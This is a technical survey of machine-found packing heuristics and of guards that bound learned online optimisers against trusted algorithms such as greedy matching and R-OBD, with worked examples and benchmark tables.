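FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in December 2023, searches for a program that scores each bin when an item arrives. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. A language model writes variations on the best programs so far, a computer tests them on a few training inputs, and the programs with the best averages become the starting point for further variations. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), from 2024, works similarly but also has the language model describe each idea in words.

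In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) measured these rules on the distributions that the searches had used. The table shows the percentage by which the number of bins each rule used exceeded a simple lower bound on the optimum.

| Sizes | Items | Best Fit | FunSearch | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 20 to 100 | 120 | 5.81 | 5.30 | – |
| Even, 20 to 100 | 1,000 | 4.94 | 2.47 | – |
| Weibull | 1,000 | 4.63 | 3.66 | 2.18 |
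| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.14 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.00 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

*HiFo-Prompt* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 5,000 Weibull items, where the lower bound averages 2,006 bins, Best Fit uses about 82 bins more than the bound and FunSearch's rule uses 16 more. Later systems have found good rules with far less searching. Zhai and colleagues needed only about 100 calls to a language model to roughly match FunSearch on items with evenly spread sizes. For 100,000 Weibull items, their rule used 0.12% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 3.75% for Best Fit.

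The gains can disappear when the bin size changes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a search system called ReEvo produced rules with an average excess of 0.78% for bins of size 100. For bins of size 300, the excess was 4.47%, worse than Best Fit's 3.83% and First Fit's 4.18%.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Sim and colleagues then compared five machine-found rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 inputs from 12 datasets. Best Fit came first, using on average 5.85% more bins than the lower bound, and won or tied for first on ten datasets. One of FunSearch's rules for evenly spread sizes came second. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every dataset, including one that also had Weibull sizes but with different parameters, and its average excess was 113%. Adjusting the constants in the programs changed the averages by no more than 2.5%.

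The ranking depended on which inputs were averaged. Sim and colleagues also searched for inputs, with item sizes from 20 to 100, on which a single rule beat all the others, and found 100 for each of nine rules. They then checked how often each rule came within 1% of the winner on the 800 inputs it had not won. Best Fit did so on 12% of them, while FunSearch's two rules for evenly spread sizes did so on 20% and 28%. The rule that reached 28% had ranked eighth on the 12 datasets.

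### What the discovered rules do

Herrmann and Pallez worked out why the rules succeed on their own distributions. If no item is smaller than 20, a bin with 15 units left can take nothing more, and that space is wasted. FunSearch's best rule for evenly spread sizes accepts a gap of up to 7 but never leaves one between 7 and 21. If no bin offers such a tight fit, the item goes into the first bin that would still have more than 21 units free, and the rule opens a new bin only if no open one qualifies. The bins it passes over stay available for items that fit better. The Weibull rule behaves roughly the same way, but this is hard to see from its code, which subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to discover its behaviour by experiment, as they would have with a neural network.

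They then wrote a simpler rule with two parameters, a and b. It puts an item into the fullest bin where the remaining gap would be at most a. If no such bin exists, it uses an ordinary rule such as First Fit, but only on bins where the gap would be more than about b. With a = 5 and b = 24, the rule used 2.7% fewer bins than Best Fit on evenly spread sizes, while FunSearch's rule used 2.0% fewer. With other settings, it also slightly beat FunSearch and EoH on Weibull sizes. Choosing the parameters took minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch made millions of calls to a language model.

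Keeping bins open helps only if suitable items arrive later. With fewer than about 90 items, FunSearch's rule for evenly spread sizes does worse than Best Fit. It does much worse on an input that is easy to construct from its published code. If every item has a size between 65 and 71, any two leave a gap of 8 to 20 in a bin of 150. The rule never leaves such a gap, so it gives every item its own bin, while the optimum puts two in each. The rule's competitive ratio is therefore at least 2, worse than the 1.7 of First Fit and Best Fit, which both pack this input optimally. Sizes from 65 to 71 are common in the training distribution, but long runs of only these sizes almost never occur, so the problem doesn't show up in the average score.

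The two-parameter rule also uses twice as many bins as the optimum on this input. Herrmann and Pallez mention a milder case, a stream of very small items, for which the rule uses up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as the optimum, where c is the bin capacity. With c = 150 and b = 24, that limit is 1.19.

### Training on harder inputs

An obvious remedy is to include such inputs in the training. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues did this for routing traffic through a computer network in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025). They gave the language model examples on which the original hand-designed rule did badly, with suggestions for improving that rule, and tested every later rule on the same examples. They report worst-case performance about 28 times better than FunSearch's. They measured the worst case only among the inputs they tested, which is weaker than a bound over all inputs.

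*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to bin packing. At regular intervals, the system searches within a distance ε of the training inputs for item sizes on which the current best rule does badly, and adds them to the training set. Liu and colleagues trained it on five Weibull inputs and tested it on five other distributions. With 5,000 items and bins of size 200, the average excess was 4.78% for EoH, 1.95% for Best Fit and 1.67% for RAISE. The RAISE figure is for the best of four values of ε, and two of the others did worse than Best Fit. With 1,000 items, Best Fit was slightly better than RAISE at three of the four bin sizes tested. The search for hard inputs prevented the collapse but left only a small advantage over Best Fit, and RAISE has no formal guarantee.

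Harder training inputs may not help if the search still ranks rules by their average performance. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, tested this on requests to language models running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Each batch has limited room, and the rule must accept or reject each request without knowing how many will follow. The baseline is first-come, first-served. The table shows each machine-found rule's average over five runs, and changes in total value are measured against the baseline's average.

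| Rule | Average gain | Streams where it does worse than the baseline | Average over the worst 5% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% loss |
| The same, with hard inputs added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% loss |
| Trained on the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% gain |
| Designed by people | 6.2% | none | 2.4% gain |

The losses occur mainly on short streams, for the same reason that FunSearch's packing rule does badly with few items. The rules optimised for a high average reject low-value requests to save room for better ones, but the stream sometimes ends before those arrive. Adding hard inputs raised both the average gain and the number of losses.

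The third rule, from a system called TAILOR, compares each candidate with the baseline on the same streams and minimises the conditional value at risk of the difference, which is the average over the worst 5% of cases. If this average favours the candidate, so does the overall average. The rule achieves less than half of the average gain but almost never does worse than first-come, first-served.

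After the search, TAILOR tests the chosen rule on about 28,000 new inputs to determine, with 99% confidence, whether it improves on the baseline even over the 5% of inputs where it compares worst. The resulting certificate is statistical and covers only one distribution of inputs, so the rule can still perform badly on a single input. Karimi and colleagues obtained certificates in 24 of 35 runs across seven problems. For online packing of items with two dimensions, such as processor time and memory, all five runs produced rules that beat First Fit on average, but none was certified.

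## Guarding a learned optimiser with a trusted algorithm

A guard limits how badly a learned optimiser can do on any input, which a statistical certificate does not. The guard simulates a trusted algorithm (a hand-designed online algorithm with a proved guarantee) on the same input. It checks each learned decision as it comes up and overrides any that could leave the final result too far behind the trusted algorithm's.

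Let R(I) be the guarded optimiser's reward on input I, and let R_π(I) be the trusted algorithm's. The designer picks a fraction ρ between 0 and 1 and a constant B ≥ 0, and aims to

maximise E[R(I)], subject to R(I) ≥ ρ · R_π(I) − B for every input I.

Li, Yang and Ren (2023), in *Learning for Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching with Robustness Guarantees*, pose the problem in this form. The problem resembles minimising average cost under a cap, except that the trusted algorithm replaces the offline optimum and past inputs replace a known distribution. If B = 0 and the trusted algorithm always earns at least a fraction c of the optimum, the guarded optimiser always earns at least a fraction ρc of the optimum. With ρ = 0.8 and c = 0.5, that is 40%. For problems with costs, the guard allows at most 1 + δ times the trusted algorithm's cost, so if that cost is always at most c times the optimum,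 the guarded optimiser's cost is always at most (1 + δ)c times the optimum.

The trusted algorithm is a convenient benchmark because its past decisions are final, whereas the offline optimum for the requests so far can change completely with the next request. The guard can also fall back on copying the trusted algorithm's decisions. However, the guard can simulate the trusted algorithm exactly only if the optimiser's decisions do not influence later requests, and it must be able to calculate what the trusted algorithm would have earned. Zhao and colleagues describe a harder setting in which an algorithm can consult only one predictor per step and gets no information about how the others would have performed, which the guards below require.

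### Matching with a different reward for each pair

The 2023 system, LOMAR, applies to edge-weighted online matching, in which the reward depends on both the request and the item. Each item has a known number of places, and the rewards for a request become known when it arrives. A platform must then assign the request to an item with a free place or turn it away, and cannot reverse the decision. In Li and colleagues' main example, the requests are users and the items are films to recommend.

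Without further assumptions, no online algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the optimum. If a platform has one item and the first request is worth 1, it may miss a reward of a million by accepting or earn nothing by refusing. If rewards lie between known limits, the greedy algorithm, which gives each request the available item with the highest reward, earns at least 1/(1 + U/L) of the optimum, where U/L is the largest ratio between the upper and lower limits for any item. When rewards lie between 1 and 10, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed at least 1/11 of the optimum.

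### The switching rule

LOMAR handles each request in four steps:

1. It simulates the trusted algorithm's choice and adds the reward to that algorithm's running total.
2. For each item with a free place, the learned model computes a threshold from the reward on offer and the item's history. LOMAR proposes the item whose reward exceeds its threshold by the most, or no item if none does.
3. It tests whether the proposal is safe.
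4. If so, it carries out the proposal. Otherwise it copies the trusted algorithm's choice, or turns the request away if that item is already full.

Checking only that the platform's reward so far is at least ρ times the trusted algorithm's does not ensure that this will remain true. Suppose the platform has one place, the largest possible reward is 10, and ρ = 0.5. A request worth 1 arrives. The trusted algorithm waits, and the learned model proposes accepting. The proposal passes the check because the platform would have 1 and the trusted algorithm 0. If the next request is worth 10, the trusted algorithm accepts it, but the platform has no place left. The platform ends with 1, although the guarantee requires at least 5.

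LOMAR therefore adds a reserve for what the trusted algorithm could still earn. For each item, it counts how many more places the platform would have used than the trusted algorithm, and multiplies this excess by the largest possible reward. The proposal is safe if

reward so far + proposed reward ≥ ρ · (trusted algorithm's reward so far + reserve) − B.

In the example with B = 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 5, so LOMAR blocks the early choice. A request worth 5 or more would pass. The request worth 1 would also pass if the platform already had a large enough lead from other items. If the platform had earned 12 from those items and the trusted algorithm had earned 8, with the same places used, the test would be 13 ≥ 0.5 × (8 + 10) = 9.

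Waiting can fail the test too. Suppose the trusted algorithm is greedy and accepts a first request worth 4, while the learned model proposes waiting for something better. With B = 0, the test requires 0 ≥ 0.5 × 4, which is false, so the platform must accept. If there is only one place, the guarded optimiser therefore never does better than greedy, however good the model is. With more places, it can copy the first choice and then turn away a request worth 3 that greedy accepts, because 4 ≥ 0.5 × 7. Setting B = 2 would allow it to turn away the first request as well, but the final reward could then fall up to 2 below half of greedy's.

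If the designer does not know the largest possible reward, LOMAR can treat it as infinite. The platform then never uses more places of any item than the trusted algorithm has used.

### Why the reserve is enough

The proof shows that the inequality in the test holds after every request. If the learned choice passes the test, the inequality holds by definition. If the platform copies the trusted algorithm, both earn the same reward w and use a place of the same item, so the left side rises by w and the right side by only ρw.

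In the remaining case, the trusted algorithm picks an item that is already full on the platform. The platform must have used at least one more place of that item than the trusted algorithm had, so the reserve already includes a maximum reward for it. When the trusted algorithm fills its place, the reserve falls by that maximum and the trusted algorithm's reward rises by no more than the same amount. The right side does not increase, so the platform can safely turn the request away. After the last request, the reserve is at least zero, so R ≥ ρR_π − B. The guarantee fails if the stated maximum is too low, for example if a reward of 20 can appear when LOMAR assumes at most 10.

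The rule changes under free disposal, which lets the platform assign more requests to an item than it has places, with only the most valuable ones counting. This suits display advertising, where extra impressions don't harm the advertiser. Accepting a request worth 1 is much less risky when one worth 10 can replace it, but later requests can also erase the learned optimiser's lead over the trusted algorithm.

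Suppose an item has two places. The platform has filled them with requests worth 3 and 8, and the trusted algorithm has filled them with two worth 5 each. If two requests worth 20 each arrive, both end with 40, so the trusted algorithm gains 30 and the platform gains 29. LOMAR therefore needs a reserve of 1 for this item. To find the reserve, it calculates how much the trusted algorithm would catch up if both replaced their lowest request, then their lowest two, and so on, and takes the largest amount.

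### Projecting a learned action onto a safe set

In smoothed online convex optimisation, where each step has an operating cost and a cost for moving, a guard can do more than accept or reject a learned action. It can choose a point in between. Li, Yang and Ren, in *Robustified Learning for Online Optimization with Memory Costs*, treat the simplest case, in which the switching cost is the distance moved. Let zₜ be the trusted algorithm's action at step t. With B = 0, the guard picks the action x closest to the learned one that satisfies

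cost before step t + fₜ(x) + ‖x − xₜ₋₁‖ + ‖x − zₜ‖ ≤ (1 + δ) · trusted algorithm's cost through step t.

The actions that satisfy this condition form the safe set, and projection moves the learned action to the nearest of them. The last term on the left, the reservation cost, accounts for returning to the trusted algorithm's position.

For example, let δ = 0.5, and suppose that the trusted algorithm has stayed at 0 and its total cost, including this step, is 12. The limit is then 18. The guarded optimiser is also at 0, and its total cost before this step is 8. The current operating cost is |x − 6|, and the learned action is 6. Every action from 0 to 6 would bring the guarded optimiser's total to 14, so a test without a reserve would allow 6. But the next operating cost might be zero at 0 and extremely steep elsewhere. The trusted algorithm would then incur no further cost, while the guarded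 optimiser would have to return to 0 at a cost of 6, which would raise its total to 20. With the reserve, the condition is 14 + x ≤ 18, so the guarded optimiser moves only to 4, from which it can return to 0 without exceeding the limit.

The safe set is never empty because it always contains the trusted algorithm's next position. By the triangle inequality, moving there directly costs no more than first returning to the trusted algorithm's current position and then making the same move as it does. The reserve covers the return, and the new limit covers the rest. If operating costs have a steepness of at least α, the trusted algorithm can be the rule that moves straight to each minimum. The guarded optimiser then has a ratio of at most (1 + δ) · max(1, 2/α).

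### Squared movement costs and late information

The triangle inequality fails if the switching cost is half the squared distance. Moving 1 and then 2 costs 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, but moving 3 at once costs 4.5. The trusted algorithm may move further away at the next step, so a reserve that covers only the return is too small. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Feedback Delay*, solve this with a larger reserve in a method called Robustness-Constrained Learning (RCL). When the switching cost depends only on the previous action and operating costs are known at once, their reserve is

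(1 + 1/s) · ‖x − zₜ‖², where s = √(1 + δ) − 1.

RCL's reserve is twice the squared distance for δ = 3 and 11 times for δ = 0.21, so a tight limit on the total cost keeps the optimiser close to the trusted algorithm. In this simplest case, a reserve of ½(1 + 1/δ) times the squared distance, or about 2.9 times for δ = 0.21, would be enough to let the guard copy the trusted algorithm without exceeding the limit. RCL's larger reserve also supports a bound on how far the guard departs from the learned actions.

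RCL also handles two complications. The switching cost may depend on several past actions, as it does for a drone whose speed now affects the effort needed later, so the reserve covers several future steps. The operating cost may also arrive late. In the meantime, RCL reserves enough to cover the most by which its operating cost could exceed 1 + δ times the trusted algorithm's, based on a known limit on how sharply the cost function curves. The true cost replaces this reserve when it arrives. RCL's total cost never exceeds 1 + δ times the trusted algorithm's on any input.

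The learned optimiser has more freedom when the trusted algorithm's cost is higher. Suppose that the operating cost is the squared distance from a target and that no information arrives late. The guard then always leaves a learned action unchanged if its squared distance from the trusted action is at most s²/3 times the trusted algorithm's cost in that step. For δ = 3, s = 1, so when the trusted algorithm's cost is 12, the guard leaves unchanged any learned action within a distance of 2 from the trusted action.

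If the trusted algorithm has incurred zero cost so far, the guarded optimiser must copy it exactly, even if the learned actions are perfect. Li and colleagues show that the optimiser avoids this problem if the trusted algorithm's switching cost is at least some ε > 0 in every step and δ is large enough. The required δ can be very large. If no two actions are more than 1 apart and ε = 0.1, their formula gives δ ≈ 41 for the squared-distance example, so the guarantee only limits the optimiser's cost to 42 times the trusted algorithm's.

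### Switching between whole algorithms

A simpler guard always takes either the trusted algorithm's action or the learned one's, and switches between them according to their costs so far. In his thesis, *Machine Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Christianson (2025) describes a deterministic switching rule by Antoniadis and colleagues whose cost is never more than nine times that of either algorithm.

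Christianson, Handina and Wierman (2022), in *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice*, consider convex costs that may be arbitrarily flat, with a switching cost equal to the distance moved. They prove that no guard of this kind can both keep its cost below three times the learned optimiser's on every input and have a finite competitive ratio. Suppose the trusted algorithm stays put at almost no cost while the learned optimiser moves 10 away. A guard that has followed the learned optimiser must eventually switch back, or its cost could become an unlimited multiple of the trusted algorithm's. If the cost of staying there then becomes high, the guard has to return to the learned optimiser, having moved a distance of 10 three times while the learned optimiser moved it once. The proof builds on line search with a predicted position, where the same factor of 3 appeared.

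Mixing the two actions avoids this limit. The methods of Christianson and colleagues take the learned action when the trusted algorithm's cost so far is large enough relative to the learned optimiser's. Otherwise, they start near the learned action and move towards the trusted one, by a distance that depends on the learned optimiser's cost in that step. The table compares these methods with projection when the switching cost equals the distance moved. In the table, c is the trusted algorithm's own ratio and ε is a small number that the designer picks.

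| Guard | Largest multiple of the trusted algorithm's cost | Largest multiple of the learned optimiser's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Projection with a reserve | 1 + δ | (1 + δ)c |
| Switching, rule of Antoniadis and colleagues | 9 | 9 |
| Switching, best consistency | of order 1/ε² | 3, plus a term of order ε |
| Mixing, with ordinary distances | of order 1/ε² | 1.41 + ε |
| Mixing, if the two actions are never more than D apart | of order D/ε | 1 + ε |

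Projection guarantees a small multiple of the trusted algorithm's cost, while mixing guarantees a small multiple of the learned optimiser's. For D = 1 and ε = 0.2, the cost of mixing is at most 1.2 times that of the learned optimiser but can be up to about 45 times that of the trusted algorithm. The second bound requires the trusted algorithm's total cost to be at least 1. Projection therefore suits a designer who mainly fears a bad model, and mixing suits one who expects the model to do far better than the trusted algorithm and wants to keep nearly all of that gain.

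### Losses that no guard can avoid

If operating costs are not convex, the points between two good actions may have very high costs, so mixing the actions is no longer safe. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) studies this case for costs that rise by at least α per unit of distance from their minimum. Its algorithm switches between the learned actions and the minima. It leaves the learned actions only when it could move to the minimum for one step and return while keeping its total cost within 1 + δ times the learned optimiser's.

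If operating costs are shallow, the learned actions can move away so quickly that this detour always adds too much cost. Rutten and colleagues prove that other deterministic algorithms have the same problem. For α = 0.2, none can have both a ratio below 1.5 with perfect predictions and a finite ratio with bad ones, even though moving to each minimum has a ratio of 10 without predictions. For α = 0.5, an algorithm can have both. Whenever both are possible, the worst-case ratio must still grow exponentially in 1/(αδ), so it rises steeply if the designer picks a smaller δ or the operating costs are shallower.

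Convexity allows much better guarantees. When actions lie on a line and costs are convex, Rutten and colleagues achieve a competitive ratio of 1 + δ with perfect predictions and 1 + 3/δ + 2/δ² with arbitrary ones. For δ = 0.2, these are 1.2 and 66. Their lower bound for the second ratio is 1/(2δ), or 2.5 for the same δ, so there may be room for improvement. But this lower bound grows without limit as δ approaches zero, so no deterministic guard can match perfect advice exactly and keep a finite ratio when predictions are arbitrary.

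A guard also needs memory, which the running totals in the tests above provide. Suppose an algorithm uses only the current cost function, the current prediction and its previous action, and behaves the same way when the problem is rescaled or rotated. Rutten and colleagues show that if such an algorithm has a finite worst-case ratio, its ratio with perfect predictions is at least roughly 1/√(8α) when α is small. For α = 0.01, that is about 3.5.

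Randomising does not remove the exponential trade-off in general. Christianson's thesis studies metrical task systems, in which an algorithm moves between states and both the states and their costs can be almost anything. It presents a randomised guard whose expected cost is at most 1 + ε times the learned optimiser's. The guard's expected cost relative to the trusted algorithm can grow exponentially in 1/ε, and the thesis proves that this is unavoidable. If the distance between states is bounded, the growth is only polynomial.

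### Safe prices in place of a trusted algorithm

Another way to guard a matching algorithm is to restrict the prices it uses. Yang's *Dual-Learning-Augmented Algorithm for Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching* does this for the free-disposal problem with a method called DULAM, which does not simulate a trusted algorithm.

Suppose that every place of item u has a price aᵤ and every request t has a value bₜ, with aᵤ + bₜ at least the reward for pairing them. The sum of all these prices and values is then at least the reward of any possible matching, including the best one. If an algorithm also keeps this sum below γ times its own reward, it earns at least 1/γ of the optimum. (In linear programming, these prices and values are called dual variables.)

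DULAM's learned model proposes a number that determines how attractive each item is for the current request and how its price changes. DULAM moves the number into a safe range that preserves both conditions, assigns the request to the item with the highest resulting score, and drops that item's least valuable request if it is over capacity. The safe range is never empty if the designer requires a guarantee of at most 50% of the optimum when each item can hold one request, 61% when it can hold ten, or 63% when it can hold very many. A lower guarantee widens the range and leaves more decisions to the model.

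This guarantee is directly relative to the optimum. Under free disposal, greedy earns at least half the optimum, so LOMAR with greedy and ρ = 0.8 guarantees 40% of it. The more elaborate algorithm in *Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching* (2020) has a ratio of about 0.509, which would raise that only to 41%. But DULAM depends on free disposal, and it does not protect a platform from falling far behind its existing system. LOMAR can provide that protection relative to any algorithm the platform chooses.

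### When the trusted algorithm is weak

A guarantee relative to a trusted algorithm can be much weaker relative to the optimum. Without free disposal and with rewards between 1 and 10, LOMAR at ρ = 0.8 is guaranteed at least 80% of greedy's reward but only 7% of the optimum. The guarantee can also weaken as the problem grows. For convex costs in d dimensions, Christianson and colleagues give d + 1 as the best known ratio that holds for every way of measuring distance. With 99 dimensions and δ = 0.2, the guarded algorithm's guaranteed ratio is 120. RCL also accepts a trusted algorithm with no finite ratio, in which case its guarantee places no limit on the cost relative to the optimum.

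A trusted algorithm with a good competitive ratio can still be a poor benchmark. In the two-season example (skis cost 100, and seasons usually last 20 days but sometimes 300), suppose a guard uses the break-even rule as its trusted algorithm and lets the learned optimiser spend up to 1 + δ times what break-even would. Break-even has a ratio of 2, so the guard guarantees a ratio of 2(1 + δ). The table compares this guard with one that directly caps the cost at 2(1 + δ) times the optimum.

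| δ | Overall guarantee | Buying days the guard allows | Lowest average cost with the guard | Lowest average cost with a direct cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 100 to 200 | 38.0 | 33.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 100 to 300 | 38.0 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 50 to 500 | 33.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 to 1,100 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

With δ = 1, the guard allows a cost of up to four times the optimum in the worst case but saves nothing on average. Break-even already achieves the optimal cost in every season of up to 100 days, so the guard tightly restricts early purchases, which would lower the average cost. In longer seasons, break-even costs twice the optimum, so the guard allows the skier to wait as long as 300 days before buying, but waiting that long doesn't help under this distribution.

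A relative guarantee is most useful when the trusted algorithm is the system already in use, which is how Li and colleagues suggest reading the constraint. A company that uses a greedy algorithm today may not care how that algorithm compares with a planner who knows the future, but it does care about losing more than 20% of its present revenue.

The guard still allows smaller losses to recur. With ρ = 0.8, a bad model could cost the platform 20% of its revenue every day without breaking the constraint. These losses are at least visible, because the simulation records what the trusted algorithm would have earned each day.

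## Training a learned optimiser together with its guard

A designer usually trains a model first and adds the guard afterwards, so the model learns decisions that work well if nothing changes them. The guard changes some of them, which can worsen average performance by more than the guarantee requires.

In the earlier ski-rental example, most seasons last 20 days, but some last 52 or 300. A model trained alone learns to buy after 20 days, but a guard with a cap of 3 makes the skier wait until day 50, just before the 52-day seasons end. The average cost is then 46, the same as under the clamp policy. A model trained with the guard in place would learn to wait until day 52, for an average cost of 41.4. The lowest average without a cap is 40, so the cap adds only 1.4 and training the model separately adds another 4.6.

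The designer trains the model and guard together by running both on past inputs and adjusting the model to lower the total cost of the guard's final decisions. *Customizing ML Predictions for Online Algorithms* (2022), first published in 2020, took a step in this direction for ski rental by learning when to buy instead of how long the season would last. If the guard's bound holds for any model, it still holds after joint training. Adjusting the model is difficult because the designer needs to know how a small change in its output would alter the final decision, and when the guard only accepts or rejects that output, a small change usually doesn't alter the decision at all.

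### A correction step that training can pass through

In their 2022 work on switching costs, Li and colleagues avoided this problem with a smooth correction step. Their method, EC-L2O (expert-calibrated learning to optimise), lets the model propose an action x̃ₜ at each step and then picks the action x that minimises

fₜ(x) + c(x, xₜ₋₁) + b · c(x, vₜ) + θ · c(x, x̃ₜ).

Here fₜ is the operating cost, c is the switching cost (based on squared distance), and vₜ is the action with the lowest current operating cost. The weight b sets how strongly the final action is pulled towards vₜ, and θ sets how strongly it is pulled towards the model's proposal. With θ = 0 and a suitable b, this is Regularized Online Balanced Descent (R-OBD), a trusted algorithm with the best possible competitive ratio for the problem.

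In the data-centre test described below, the operating cost is half the squared distance from a target, and the switching cost is five times the squared distance moved. If θ = 0.5 and b has its recommended value, the final action is a weighted average of the previous action (57.6%), the target (13.6%) and the model's proposal (28.8%). Suppose the previous action was 0, the target is 10, and the best action would be 6. A model trained alone might propose 6, which the correction step would change to 3.1. A model trained through the correction step can learn to propose about 16, so that the final action is about 6.

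Exaggerated proposals are risky, though. Let η be the model's squared error divided by the optimal cost, as defined earlier. The proved limit on EC-L2O's ratio rises with η, and a proposal of 16 where the optimum is 6 makes η large. Li and colleagues therefore train on a weighted sum of two losses,

μ × average of max(η − η₀, 0) + (1 − μ) × average cost after correction.

The first part penalises errors above a tolerated level η₀, and the second is the operator's final cost. With μ = 0 the proposals may become arbitrarily poor, and with μ = 1 the final cost has no effect on training. The test used μ = 0.6 by default.

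For the costs in that test, the formulas of Li and colleagues give these worst-case ratios:

| Error η | Unguarded model, at least | EC-L2O with θ = 0.5, at most | R-OBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.36 | 3.70 |
| 0.2 | 3.10 | 2.86 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 3.61 | 3.70 |
| 1 | 11.50 | 4.86 | 3.70 |

The correction step makes the bound grow more slowly but doesn't cap it on every input, so it is a weaker guard than those in the previous section. Li and colleagues trace this to a result by Rutten and colleagues, who proved that with squared switching costs, no algorithm can both have a finite ratio for arbitrary predictions and beat R-OBD's ratio when predictions are perfect. This is because an algorithm with a finite ratio must keep its own cost at zero while the optimal cost so far is zero. It therefore can't start moving early, even if it has a perfect prediction that the target is about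 to jump.

### The data-centre test

The test simulated a data centre that reduces its electricity use when a small local grid runs short of wind and solar power. The target is the shortage in each hour, and the action is the reduction. Li and colleagues took hourly weather data for 2015 and added artificial variations to the first two months to make 1,400 training days. They used the third month to choose settings and the remaining nine for testing. Since the training data came from winter, the test inputs followed a noticeably different distribution.

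R-OBD's worst observed ratio was close to the theoretical minimum, but its average cost was very high. The unguarded model had a much lower average cost but a high worst ratio. Two other methods combined R-OBD with the separately trained model, one by switching between them and the other through the same correction step. Both had lower worst ratios than the model alone but much higher average costs. EC-L2O had a lower average cost than even the unguarded model, and its worst ratio was not much above R-OBD's.

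The correction step improved on the model's average here because the test months differed from the training months. The model proposed poor actions on many of the unfamiliar days, but the correction step does not depend on training data and still pulled the action towards a sensible value. A correction step cannot normally be expected to improve on the average of a well-trained model. Li and colleagues expect the unguarded model to have the lowest average if the training and test distributions match and the model is large enough and well trained.

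### Why early overrides stop a model from learning

LOMAR, the guard for online matching from the previous section, either carries out the model's choice or replaces it with the trusted algorithm's. Li and colleagues found that this causes a problem at the start of training. An untrained model makes bad choices, so the guard overrides nearly all of them. The platform then earns a good reward whatever the model proposes, so reinforcement learning has almost no differences in reward to learn from.

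Training the model alone first would partly solve this, but it takes extra time, and the model may settle into habits that don't suit the guard. Li and colleagues instead soften the switch during training. Let s be the slack in the guard's test, which is positive if the model's choice passes and negative if it fails. The training run follows the model with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s/t)),

where t is a number called the temperature. (The published formula attaches this probability to the trusted algorithm's choice, apparently by mistake.) A choice that fails by 2 has a 38% chance of going ahead if t = 4, but only a 2% chance if t = 0.5. Training starts with a high temperature, so the model experiences the results of its own choices, and lowers it later so that the model adapts to the real guard. The platform uses the strict test once training is over, so the guarantee does not change. Training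 took less than eight hours on one graphics processor, about as long as training the model alone.

### How much the matching results improve

The main test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. Each instance had 10 films and 60 users, and the platform could recommend each film once. Li and colleagues trained on 20,000 instances and tested on 1,000 others. The trusted algorithm was the greedy one, and the guard required at least 40% of its reward (ρ = 0.4).

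| Method | Average reward | Worst observed ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 13.209 | 1 |
| Unguarded model | 12.909 | 0.544 |
| Guarded, trained with the guard | 12.364 | 0.819 |
| Guarded, trained alone | 12.315 | 0.800 |
| Greedy | 11.000 | 0.723 |

Adding the guard to the separately trained model lowers the average reward by 0.594. Joint training recovers 0.049 of this, or about 8%, which is a gain of 0.4% of the total reward. With stricter guards, the gain was 0.6% at ρ = 0.6 and 0.3% at ρ = 0.8, where joint training also slightly lowered the worst ratio. Most of the improvement over greedy comes from using a model, while the guard provides most of the protection.

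The guarded models had better worst ratios than both greedy and the unguarded model, probably because those two do badly on different instances. But these ratios are only the lowest among 1,000 test instances. The proved guarantee is much weaker, for example less than 7% of the optimum if rewards can range from 1 to 5.

A second test assigned tasks to workers on the crowdsourcing platform gMission. When the test instances resembled the training instances, joint training again helped by only 0.4% at ρ = 0.4. Li and colleagues then took models trained on instances with 10 workers and 60 tasks and tested them on instances with 100 of each. The unguarded model's average reward was 32.94, far below the greedy algorithm's 40.83.

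| ρ | Guarded, trained alone | Guarded, trained with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33.58 | 37.03 |
| 0.6 | 34.97 | 38.52 |
| 0.8 | 37.94 | 39.39 |
| 0.9 | 39.77 | 40.33 |

At ρ = 0.4, joint training raised the reward by 10%, the largest difference it made. The guard had done little for the separately trained model because that model already earned about 80% of greedy's reward, twice what the guard required. But every guarded model earned less than greedy alone, so the platform would have done best to use greedy without the model.

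### Charging batteries for electric vehicles

Robustness-Constrained Learning (RCL), the projection method from the previous section, keeps the cost within 1 + δ times the trusted algorithm's. Li and colleagues, who proposed RCL, also train the model through the projection. In their main test, the action is a single number, so the safe set is an interval. If the learned action falls outside it, the guard moves it to the nearest end, and a small change in the model's output has no effect at that step. The model learns from the steps where the guard does not change its action, and from how those actions widen or narrow the safe set later.

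The test concerned a battery that supports charging stations. The operator wants to keep the battery close to a set level of charge without charging or discharging it too sharply. The data came from stations in the Netherlands between January and June 2019, with two months each for training, tuning and testing. The model was a small recurrent neural network, which took two minutes to train on a laptop with the guard and one minute without it. The table gives costs as multiples of the optimum.

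| δ | Trained alone: average | Trained alone: worst | Trained with the guard: average | Trained with the guard: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.478 | 2.21 | 1.470 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.243 | 2.42 | 1.114 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.086 | 2.42 | 1.053 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1.074 | 3.03 | 1.044 | 1.30 |

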